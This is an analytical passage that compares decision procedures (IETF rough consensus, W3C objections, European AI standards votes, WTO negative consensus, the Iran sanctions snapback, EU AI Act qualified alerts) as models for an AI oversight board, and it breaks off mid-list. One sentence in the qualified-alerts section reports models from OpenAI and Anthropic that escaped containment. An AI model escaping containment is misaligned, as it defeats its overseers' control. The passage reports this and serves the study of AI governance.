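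Voting is impractical at the IETF because anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so there is no roll of members who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, is the usual guide to the IETF's method. It quotes a 1992 motto that rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favor of "rough consensus and running code". Running code is working software, which is supposed to count for more than a design on paper.

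### Answering an objection instead of outvoting it

Resnick recommends that a chair ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then ask the objectors why. The group can then change the proposal, persuade the objector, or decide that the problem is real but not worth fixing. If the chair instead asks whether everyone likes proposal A, she will hear complaints, because every design has drawbacks. She may hear more when she asks about proposal B, and may conclude that the group is deadlocked.

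Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is elegant. The others agree with him, but they already have working code similar to X, and nobody has tested Y. The chair can declare rough consensus for X even if he still objects, but only if she finds that the group has properly weighed and answered his objection.

The number of people on each side matters little. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people say a protocol is ready, and a few say it will congest the network and has no way to back off. If nobody answers the objection, there is not even rough consensus. In another, half a dozen experts choose a well-understood algorithm over a new one that a single member prefers. He recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from his company, to write in support of the new one. The chair asks each of them for further information, and none of them has any. She can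 then declare rough consensus for the well-understood algorithm, despite the hundred messages supporting the new one.

The second example is relevant to attempts to gain control of a board by adding members. A faction that adds four allies to a nine-member board gains four votes, but under rough consensus those votes don't help it unless the new members bring an argument.

Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, which shows roughly where opinion lies without suggesting a vote. The hum is meant only to help the chair decide where to start the discussion. When opinion is evenly split, some groups have tossed a coin to choose which proposal to discuss first. If that proposal turns out to have a fatal flaw, the group still has to fix it or drop it.

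Resnick also rejects two kinds of agreement that a vote would accept. One is capitulation, when a tired minority stops arguing although nobody has answered its objection. The other is horse-trading, when two sides each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal. Rejecting horse-trading makes sense for engineering faults, since a favor does not fix a bug, but it makes less sense for a body divided over AI. If the cautious members accept a release in exchange for a larger testing budget, each side may have given up something it values less for something it values more.

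The IETF may not follow this account closely. RFC 7282 is informational and changes no rules, though in July 2026 *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) proposed new text for the section of the IETF's rules on decisions. While RFC 7282 was still a draft, *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that it went beyond existing practice, under which the group's dominant view generally prevails. Resnick accepts that older IETF documents describe rough consensus that way, and complains that groups often let the majority win without considering the minority. A body that copied the method should therefore expect it to drift back towards voting.

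### The chair and the appeals

Rough consensus moves power from the majority to the chair, who decides whether the group has answered an objection. She is supposed to use her own technical judgment and explain to the objector why the group is going ahead. An area director, who supervises several working groups, appoints the chairs and can replace them. Each year the IETF draws ten volunteers by lot to choose people for its senior posts, including about half the area directors, so a faction would find it hard to install a friendly chair.

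An objector who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal on two grounds, according to BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector*: the group did not adequately consider the objector's views, or it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the standard. The appeal goes first to the chair, then to the area director, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the area directors, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). According to the IAB, the objector must appeal within two months of the decision becoming public, describe the facts in detail and state the remedy they want. The IAB has the last word on whether the group followed the procedures, but it cannot make decisions that belong to the IESG.

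Appeals are easy to file but take a lot of work to hear. An early version of an IETF proposal reports that some participants argue people have used them to stall. The July 2026 version, *Requiring Support for Appeals* (2026), would make anyone appealing to the IESG or the IAB find supporters first. The early version required three. An appellant who moved on from the IESG to the IAB would need new supporters.

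On the nine-member body from the earlier example, that rule would let one of the four cautious members appeal with the support of the other three. The three sceptics could not appeal without a swing member. After one appeal, the cautious four would have no supporters left, so they could not take it further on their own. The rule barely restrains anyone in a large organisation, but on a small board it could prevent a minority from appealing.

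A lack of appeals does not prove that everyone is content. BTW Media points out that people may not object because they expect to lose more than they would gain.

### A vote on copy protection in browsers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets standards for web pages and browsers. Unlike the IETF it has members, mostly companies and other organisations, so it can hold a vote when consensus fails. It treats a decision as having consensus if a substantial number of participants support it and nobody registers a formal objection. Since 2023 a formal objection has gone through these steps:

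1. The objector registers the objection and gives reasons.
2. W3C's staff talk to both sides and look for a solution that the objector will accept. They have up to 90 days.
3. If they fail, a council hears the objection. It consists of the chief executive and the members of two standing boards, one for technical architecture and one for general strategy, apart from any who step aside or whom the others exclude.
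4. The council tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a simple majority decides and the council's chair breaks any tie.
5. The council publishes its reasons, along with any minority opinion.
6. Members can appeal. If 5% of them support the appeal, the whole membership votes.

Before the council existed, Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director, ruled on objections himself. His most disputed ruling concerned Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets browsers play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that was a W3C member at the time, objected because American law lets companies sue people who break copy protection, even security researchers looking for flaws. It wanted members to promise not to sue such researchers. Berners-Lee overruled the objections in July 2017, and the EFF launched the first appeal in W3C's history.

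In the vote that September, 108 members supported his decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Fewer than half of the members voted. Excluding abstentions, 65% of the votes were in support, two votes short of two-thirds. A simple majority was enough, so W3C published the standard, and the EFF resigned.

W3C had heard the EFF's argument many times, so in one sense it had answered it. But the two sides disagreed about whether researchers' legal safety should be a condition of the standard, not about whether the software worked, and no test could settle that. The main argument for publishing the standard was that video companies would use copy protection anyway, and major browsers had already built it in. Those companies could have managed without the standard more easily than the EFF could accept it.

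Big companies sometimes lose as well. In 2022 Berners-Lee overruled objections from Google, Apple and Mozilla to decentralised identifiers, a standard for online identities that no central registry controls. The decision did them little harm, since they didn't have to support the identifiers in their browsers.

### AI Preferences: two missed deadlines

A dispute over AI is now straining the IETF's own method. In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group to give websites a standard way to state whether AI companies may use their content. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page lists the main products as a vocabulary of preferences and a way to attach them to content, for example in robots.txt, the file that gives a website's instructions to automated crawlers. Enforcing the preferences is outside the group's remit.

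Among the participants, publishers want to appear in search results without AI systems summarising their articles or training on them, while AI companies need the content. The EFF is involved again, this time in support of crawlers. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, defends automated access because journalists, researchers and watchdog groups rely on it. The stakes are unusually high for a voluntary standard because, as Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, most of the largest American and European model developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to follow such machine-readable preferences.

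Both documents were due at the end of August 2025. In September the chairs issued a last call, the final round of comments before a group submits its work. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants raised fundamental problems. The most important was that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Asking publishers whether anyone may use AI on their pages is a bit like asking whether anyone may use the Python programming language on them. Search engines, for example, use AI at almost every stage. The group accepted the point and began to define preferences by what the content is used for, such as training a model or showing excerpts in search results.

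This is rough consensus working as Resnick describes it. A few people found a flaw that a majority might have voted through, and the group changed course. Changing course also made the group miss its deadline, which the IETF moved to August 2026. A summary of the November 2025 meeting on the IETF group's website described it as effectively "back to square one".

The group missed the second deadline too. In March 2026 one of its chairs, Mark Nottingham, said that the group made progress at its meetings but little in between, according to minutes on the same IETF site. The April draft of the vocabulary, by Keller and Thomson (2026), carried a warning that none of its contents reflected consensus. Cooper reports that by early November the group had nearly settled its definition of AI training and provisionally agreed on most of its definition of search. Participants were still arguing over how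 AI systems use web pages after training, for example when a chatbot looks something up to answer a question. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) had listed a broad category of this kind among the main disputes in August 2025. In November 2026 Nottingham polled the IETF mailing list about another meeting in February 2027.

While the group argued, others built their own systems. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes one from the internet company Cloudflare and another from a collective backed mainly by American publishers. Then, on 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support a signal that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had just proposed. To use the signal, a website adds a few lines to robots.txt to tell all participating crawlers not to use its content for AI training, so it no longer needs a separate rule for each company.

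Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* is a draft of a kind that anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Cooper notes that it may still become the standard in practice, because the four companies backing it are the largest providers of search and AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites relying on two older Microsoft tags will lose their opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new signal.

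OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* presents the signal as a voluntary step that draws on the group's work. This description is partly true, since the signal borrows the group's definition of training, the part of its work closest to agreement. The signal has no equivalent for search, although Cooper argues the companies could have included one. The companies chose what the signal covers, and publishers get something useful about a year after the first deadline.

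Nobody could capture the group through a vote, because it does not vote. But when it could not decide, the outcome depended on who could act without it, and four companies with crawlers and search engines could do much more than a publisher. The IETF's respect for running code makes this imbalance worse, because companies with many engineers can produce it whenever they like.

### Peterson's qualified consensus

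Randall Peterson, who studies boards at London Business School, recommends a rule for company directors that resembles W3C's definition of consensus. Under his rule, a decision passes if a majority is in favor and nobody thinks it is fundamentally wrong. Directors who would have preferred something else are expected to go along with it.

On a nine-member body, this means five votes in favor and no fundamental objection. One member can block a decision, as under unanimity, but a mere preference against it is not enough. That should make decisions easier on most questions. If five members want a model tested for four months and the others would prefer two or eight, few of them could honestly call four months fundamentally wrong.

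But a member who puts the chance of catastrophe from a model's release at 10% will think the release fundamentally wrong and block it. If the body wants to order a hold instead, a sceptic who thinks the hold will deny patients a cure can block that just as sincerely. On the questions that divide the factions most, the rule therefore gives the same result as requiring unanimity, and the default outcome stands.

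The two methods differ in who judges the objection. Under Peterson's rule, the objector decides whether her objection is fundamental, so the rule depends on her restraint. In the IETF, the chair can tell an objector that the group has answered her objection and move on. Peterson's rule suits a small board whose members will work together for years and would be embarrassed to use a veto often. It is riskier for a board whose members believe lives depend on the result, because they have little reason to hold back.

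### What a body deciding on a dangerous model lacks

IETF engineers who disagree about a protocol still agree that it should not congest the network, and they can run the code to find out whether it does. Members of an AI oversight body can settle some objections in the same way, for example by checking a model's logs. But the chair has no test for how much risk is acceptable. If she declares an objection about acceptable risk answered, she has chosen a level of risk for everyone.

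That also makes a trusted chair harder to find. A sceptical chair could dismiss fears about a future model as speculation because nobody has yet seen the harm, while a cautious one could find that no evidence of safety is ever enough to resolve the objection. Either way, one person could override eight. An appeal would help only if the people hearing it were less divided than the body. A board could reduce the problem by appointing a chair from outside both factions and letting her rule only on whether someone has given a relevant answer. The members would then vote on whether the answer is good enough.

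IETF standards are voluntary, so a company that loses an argument can ignore the result or build something else. This gives the majority a reason to listen, since a standard that the main software makers refuse to use is worthless. Adopting rough consensus would not give members of an AI oversight body the same freedom to walk away. A majority that can order a model's release does not need the minority's cooperation, and a cautious member who loses cannot escape a catastrophe by resigning. A developer that dislikes the body's decisions may be able to leave it, unless the law or a contract prevents that.

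A body could still borrow the duty to answer objections and then vote as usual. Suppose seven of nine members want to release a model, and the other two point out an unexplained six-hour gap in the monitoring logs. Seven votes would be enough under most thresholds, but under a duty to answer, the company would first have to explain the gap. If the explanation was a failed server, the body could vote that day. If nobody could explain the gap within 14 days, the members would vote anyway, but the seven would have to state in writing why they were willing to release the model without an explanation.

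Such a rule needs limits, or the two could raise a new objection every fortnight. The body could set a deadline for objections, with an exception for those based on new evidence, and ask each objector what finding would settle the matter. If a member answers that no finding would, the disagreement is about acceptable risk, and the body can vote on it right away.

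## European AI standards: national votes under a deadline

The IETF missed its deadlines for a voluntary standard. The committee writing Europe's AI standards also ran late, but a law was due to take effect while it worked. Its parent organisations changed the committee's procedure partway through to speed up the work, and the EU postponed the law.

### Why the AI Act depends on standards

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, to manage risks, use suitable data and make their systems accurate. It does not specify how accurate the systems must be or which tests to run. EU product laws have left such details to technical standards since 1985, as the European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved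 and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it complies with the law. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to prove compliance some other way.

Two private organisations write the standards. CEN covers most subjects and CENELEC covers electrical ones. Both have national members from the same 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21, known as JTC 21, to work on AI. Its participants include companies, researchers, consumer groups and charities from more than 20 countries, according to the Council of the EU. Commission officials attend but cannot vote.

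### Consensus first, then votes

CEN and CENELEC take their basic definitions from a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* gives the one for consensus: general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. This resembles the IETF's rough consensus, except that votes follow. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out the steps:

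1. A working group of experts writes a draft.
2. The committee's chair judges whether there is consensus. If there isn't, the national delegations can decide by majority, but they must record any sustained opposition.
3. In a 12-week "Enquiry", the public can comment on the draft and the countries vote on it.
4. The committee decides what to do about each comment. If the vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes, it can publish the standard.
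5. Otherwise the countries hold a Formal Vote on the final text, which takes eight weeks.

The votes have two tests each. The ISO figures come from a training text by Standards Norway:

| Body | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favor | no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | 55% of votes in favor | countries in favor have 65% of the population of all countries voting |
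| CENELEC | more than half of votes in favor | 71% of weighted votes in favor |

ISO's second test is often harder to pass than the first. If 30 participating countries vote and no others do, 20 votes in favor pass the first test, but the other 10 are a third of the total, and the second test allows only a quarter. The draft therefore needs 23 votes in favor. If 10 more ISO members from outside the committee also vote yes, 20 of the original 30 are enough, because the 10 votes against are then exactly a quarter of the total.

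For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all 34 countries and once for the 29 in the European Economic Area (EEA), which here means the EU plus Norway and Iceland. If the EEA countries approve a standard, it passes even if the full count fails. The UK and Türkiye, which have about a quarter of the total population, therefore cannot block a standard that the EEA countries approve. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* says that the two bodies adapted their rules to comply with a 2022 EU regulation.

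### One vote through the weights

Suppose all 34 countries vote on a draft standard for testing AI systems for bias. Germany, France and Austria vote against it because they think the tests are too weak, and the other 31 vote in favor. Under CEN's rules, the result is:

| Count | Countries in favor | Population in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | 31 (91%) | 74.3% | passes |
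| 29 EEA countries | 26 (90%) | 64.7% | fails |

The two counts give different results, so CEN's Technical Board, which supervises the committees, discusses the draft. If the Board can't reach consensus, the EEA countries decide by another weighted vote. Three countries can therefore stop a standard that 31 others support.

The same votes would approve it under CENELEC's rules. CENELEC gives each country between 3 and 29 votes, which favors small countries relative to their population. The 26 EEA countries in favor would have 79.6% of the weighted votes. For each of the joint committee's standards, one of the two organizations takes the lead and its rules apply. The committee can switch the lead by simple majority, so in principle a majority that expected to lose under one set of rules could choose the other.

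Small countries can also block a standard under CEN's rules. Any fourteen of the 29 EEA countries can defeat the 55% test, and the fourteen smallest have only 9% of the EEA's population. Both tests exclude abstentions, so an abstention can change the result. If Italy abstains, Germany and France together have 38% of the remaining EEA population and can block the standard without Austria.

### The October 2025 measures

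The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The deadline passed, and the Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

They first limited the committee's other work. On 30 September 2025, they stopped registering proposals for AI standards that the Commission had not requested. The pause would last until the requested standards had been through their Enquiries (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

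Two weeks later the Technical Boards of both organisations went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its Enquiry, the committee would skip the Formal Vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

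The usual rules already let a committee skip the Formal Vote, but only if it has accepted no technical changes after the Enquiry. A committee that postpones all comments meets that condition, however good the comments are.

The decision moved the work from the usual consensus-based process to selected experts. CEN-CENELEC called the measures "exceptional and temporary" and said every draft would still go through a public Enquiry. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved had already opposed the decision.

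A year later, on 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had listed the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The listing is weak evidence that the small drafting group worked, because CEN-CENELEC was already about to send EN 18286 to its Enquiry when it announced the measures. The standard was therefore probably not one of the six most delayed drafts.

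By then the EU had moved the deadlines. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys, it moved the deadline by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates.

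### Why the standards were late

Disagreement about risk was one cause. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and adopting it would have saved a lot of work. The Commission rejected it as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management because the standard used "risk" in a different sense and had a different purpose. Management standards generally deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a hiring system that quietly rejects older applicants may pose little risk to the company using it but a serious risk to the applicants.

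The committee was also short of people who understood both the law and technical testing. A standard has to turn a legal duty into tests that different laboratories can repeat with the same result. Engineers know how to write such tests but may know little about discrimination law, and the reverse is true of many rights groups. The Commission's evaluation of the wider standards system found that groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part, and lack awareness and skills in standardisation.

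JTC 21 also had to cover eight articles of the Act while working on other standards. It started before the law was final. The Commission made its first request in 2023, the EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the Commission did not issue an amended request until 2025.

It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed, but JTC 21's six most delayed drafts had not reached a national vote, so a blocking minority did not hold them up. Lowering the threshold from 65% to 50% would not have helped them. The pause on new proposals dealt with workload, and the small drafting group could at least make writing quicker. Skipping the Formal Vote saves eight weeks, plus the time needed to deal with comments, but the first standard took about 18 months longer than the original deadline allowed.

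None of these measures settles what counts as an acceptable risk to people's rights. A small group may reach agreement faster because it leaves out some people who disagree.

### Changing the rules partway through

CEN and CENELEC had good reasons to act. Companies faced legal duties without an agreed way to meet them, and waiting to resolve every objection could have left companies in that position for years. An imperfect standard that is improved later may well be better than none.

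Normally, a country can vote yes in the Enquiry while asking for a stronger test, then vote no in the Formal Vote if the committee refuses. The October measures skip the Formal Vote, and the country's request waits for the next version of the standard. A country that cares a lot about the change therefore has to vote no in the Enquiry, so the shortcut may produce more opposition than the usual procedure would.

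Publication also shifts the need for a majority from the standard's supporters to its critics. Before publication, Germany, France and Austria can hold up the standard on bias until the others strengthen it, because they have just over 35% of the EEA's population. Afterwards, the weak standard stays in place unless it is amended, which requires the same majority as adopting it did, so the three would need the support of countries with 65% of the population. JTC 21 promised to start on the next version immediately but did not commit to accepting any comments.

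The measures can look like capture to people who lose influence through them, and the comparison is partly fair. The measures were quick, and companies that have built their systems around a published standard will resist changing it. However, the Technical Boards made the decision, not a faction inside JTC 21, and the measures did not change which countries could vote. Opponents could still defeat a draft in its Enquiry.

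The timing is harder to defend, because by October 2025 the participants knew what was in the drafts and who objected to them, and could predict who would gain or lose from any change in procedure. An AI oversight body could avoid this by writing its emergency procedure in advance. Under the nine-member body's charter, for example, a testing rule that is six months late might go to one cautious member, one sceptic and one swing member for drafting, and then to the full body for a single vote at the usual threshold. The rule would expire after a year unless the body answered the outstanding objections and voted to renew it.

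### Industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says large technology companies dominate the writing of the standards. It found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the national body working on AI standards in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands, as Euronews (2025) reported. One critic told Euronews that an AI system could follow the standards, carry the EU's CE mark and still be biased.

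CEN-CENELEC replies that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, and that it has a task group working to include more people. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It adds that companies have technical knowledge the work needs and are the main users of the standards. A small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management. The EU also pays a total of about €4.2 million a year for all the standards work of four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups.

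Both sets of figures may be right, since one covers three national bodies and the other the European committee. But outsiders can't check either side's account of JTC 21, because the committee doesn't publish its minutes or its experts' affiliations. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" might be a consultant whose client is a technology company, so Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

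The Commission argues that drafts are not yet law, so the public has no overriding right to see the documents behind them. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter of April 2026 that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In November she asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

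The October measures probably strengthened the critics' case. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in JTC 21 but have no vote. Under the definition of consensus, their sustained opposition can count as much as a country's. Once the committee moves to a vote, their main formal means of influence is submitting comments, and the measures postponed the answers to those comments. Choosing the drafting group from experts who were "already active" also favors organisations that can afford to pay someone to attend meetings for years.

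### If the standards never arrive

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A committee of EU governments votes on the specifications, and companies that follow them get the same presumption of compliance as those that follow the standards.

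The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026, ten months after the original deadline, it said it had no plans for common specifications and might publish guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October 2026 it proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules on when it can use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It also wants to let other standards organisations contribute, which would weaken the position of CEN and CENELEC.

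A fallback can encourage agreement if everyone on the committee expects to dislike the result. A company that fears strict rules from the Commission has a reason to settle for a moderate standard. But a consumer group that expects the Commission to be stricter than JTC 21 has a reason to hold out. A faction on an oversight body would have the same reason if it expected the arbitrator to take its side.

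The threat also has to be believable, and postponing the law made it less so. Companies that dislike the Act's duties have now seen late standards followed by a delay of at least a year in the duties themselves. This gives them less reason to hurry before December 2027, though it doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose.

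## Decisions that stand unless others unite to stop them

A European AI standard needs a weighted majority before it can take effect. In some other bodies, a decision takes effect unless enough members unite to reject it. In the strongest version, reverse consensus, only a unanimous vote can reject it. If the nine-member body used reverse consensus for holding back models, one member could hold back a model even if the other eight voted against doing so.

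That sounds reckless, but governments have agreed to such rules when they expected the losing side to block a decision otherwise.

### How trade law removed the loser's veto

Until 1995, countries took trade disputes to panels under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing country could block it. Many losers accepted rulings anyway, since they wanted others to comply when they won.

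The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995 and reversed the rule. A panel's ruling now takes effect unless one side appeals or every member agrees to reject it, which is unlikely because the winning side would have to agree too. The Office of the US Trade Representative calls this "negative consensus" in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). The same rule covers retaliation, so the country facing it cannot block it alone. For example, SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that the WTO authorised the EU to take countermeasures against the United States in a dispute over American duties on Spanish olives.

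In return for losing their veto, countries gained a right of appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body. It has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Its rulings also take effect unless every WTO member rejects them.

### One country emptied the court

The WTO kept its old rule of consensus for appointments to the Appellate Body, so any country can block one. The United States began blocking all new appointments in 2017. Judges left as their terms ended, and on 11 December 2019 only one remained, though three are needed to hear a case.

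By blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, the United States also weakened the panels. A country that loses before a panel can appeal, and because nobody can hear the appeal, the ruling never takes effect. Every losing country therefore has something close to its old veto. The United States used this itself in February 2026, when it appealed a ruling against its clean energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

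A group of 130 WTO members keeps proposing to start filling the vacant seats on the Appellate Body, and the United States keeps refusing. It had blocked the proposal 91 times by October 2025 (Knolle, *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time*, 2025) and 96 times by 21 April 2026, when all seven seats were vacant (Kanth, *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*, 2026). In June 2026 the EU complained again that the WTO no longer guarantees a binding ruling with a right of appeal (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026). The EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but this agreement does not bind the United States.

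The 130 are 78% of the WTO's 166 members. That would be enough to excuse a country from its trade obligations, which takes three-quarters of members according to Forethought, but not enough to appoint a judge.

Under presidents of both parties, the United States has made the serious complaint that the judges invented obligations governments had never accepted. Reverse consensus made any such error hard to correct, because a ruling stood even if almost every government thought it was wrong. Blocking appointments was one of the few ways to restrain the judges. If three-quarters of the members could have overturned a ruling, the United States would have had another remedy, though it might not have found enough support to use it.

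### Restarting UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, restoring UN sanctions would normally have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains that the drafters of resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, deliberately avoided this. They had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back.

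UN News (2025) describes the procedure in the resolution's eleventh paragraph. It ran as follows in 2025:

1. On 28 August, France, Germany and the UK notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. This started a 30-day clock.
2. On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. South Korea had tabled it because it held the presidency that month. CGTN (2025) gives the result as four in favor, nine against and two abstentions, when adoption needed nine votes in favor. The four were China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria, according to The Independent's *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote* (2025).
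3. On 26 September, the Council rejected another draft, as the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* (2025) records. Russia and China had proposed a delay until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for diplomacy, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025).
4. On the evening of 27 September, New York time, the sanctions returned.

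The vote count hardly mattered, because France or the UK could have vetoed the draft even if thirteen members had wanted to continue the relief. Germany was not on the Council, so it could have started the countdown alone but would have needed a permanent member to veto the draft.

Britain, France and Germany had the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran, but it was due to expire with Security Council Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. They offered to postpone that date if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks. When Iran did not meet these conditions, they had only weeks left to use the power. A faction on an AI oversight body would have the same reason to act early if its right to call a hold expired at the end of the year.

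The restored sanctions, by contrast, have no end date. Lifting them requires a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A participant could therefore use a 30-day procedure to restore sanctions that might last for decades.

### Who decides whether the trigger is valid?

Before the vote on 19 September, Russia objected that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use the procedure, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia also accused the three European governments of being "chronic violators" themselves. The New Region's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose Iran sanctions* (2025) reports that Iran said the vote violated international law. The Europeans answered that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits on enriched uranium for years.

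Resolution 2231 let a participant judge whether a breach was significant, but did not specify who would settle a dispute over whether the notice was valid. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the procedure two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council's president declined to act. In 2025 South Korea put the required draft to a vote despite Russia's objection. Whoever chairs the body can therefore decide whether an automatic procedure goes ahead.

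The dispute also continued after the procedure ended. In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China told the UN that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule, which would mean that the old sanctions were not in force. A company that doubts the validity of a hold might similarly release its model and argue about the rules afterwards. An AI body's charter should therefore say that a hold takes effect when the required members sign it and that the company must comply while anyone challenges it, which is fair only if the hold is short.

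### The EU's qualified alerts

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on these models. The panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. A model is presumed to meet those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

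An alert is not a minority power. It takes a majority of the panel's members, which means 31 of the current 60. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets lower thresholds for weaker steps:

| Members needed, out of 60 | What they can ask for | Who decides whether it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a hearing with outside groups | the panel's chair |
| 20 | a company's documents | the AI Office |
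| 31 | action on a qualified alert | the AI Office |

The AI Office has two weeks to respond to an alert. It can demand information, evaluate the model, require the company to reduce the risk, or close the alert without acting. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, so the AI Office can delay the deadline by asking for more information. The model stays on the market in the meantime.

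The Commission's spokesman said in September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But an alert only requires the AI Office to consider using these powers. It changes nothing unless the AI Office acts, whereas the sanctions on Iran returned because the Security Council did not act to stop them.

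There is no public sign that the panel had issued an alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes its work that autumn without mentioning one. Panel members had suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. Since the AI Office was already investigating, an alert would have added little. The high threshold is probably not the explanation. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophic risk, among the members, and it called a special meeting on loss of control in October. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from campaigners urging the AI Office to take every available step, up to fines and removing models from the market.

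Alerts would have been more useful a year earlier. According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission had planned to rely on them from August 2025 until it gained its full powers in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so no one could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

### A 21-day hold

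An AI oversight body could copy the automatic start of the Iran procedure and add an automatic end. Suppose a company may release models unless the nine-member body objects, and the charter contains these rules:

1. Any three members can start a 21-day hold on a release, a test or a training run. They must sign a statement of what worries them and what evidence they want.
2. Seven votes end the hold early.
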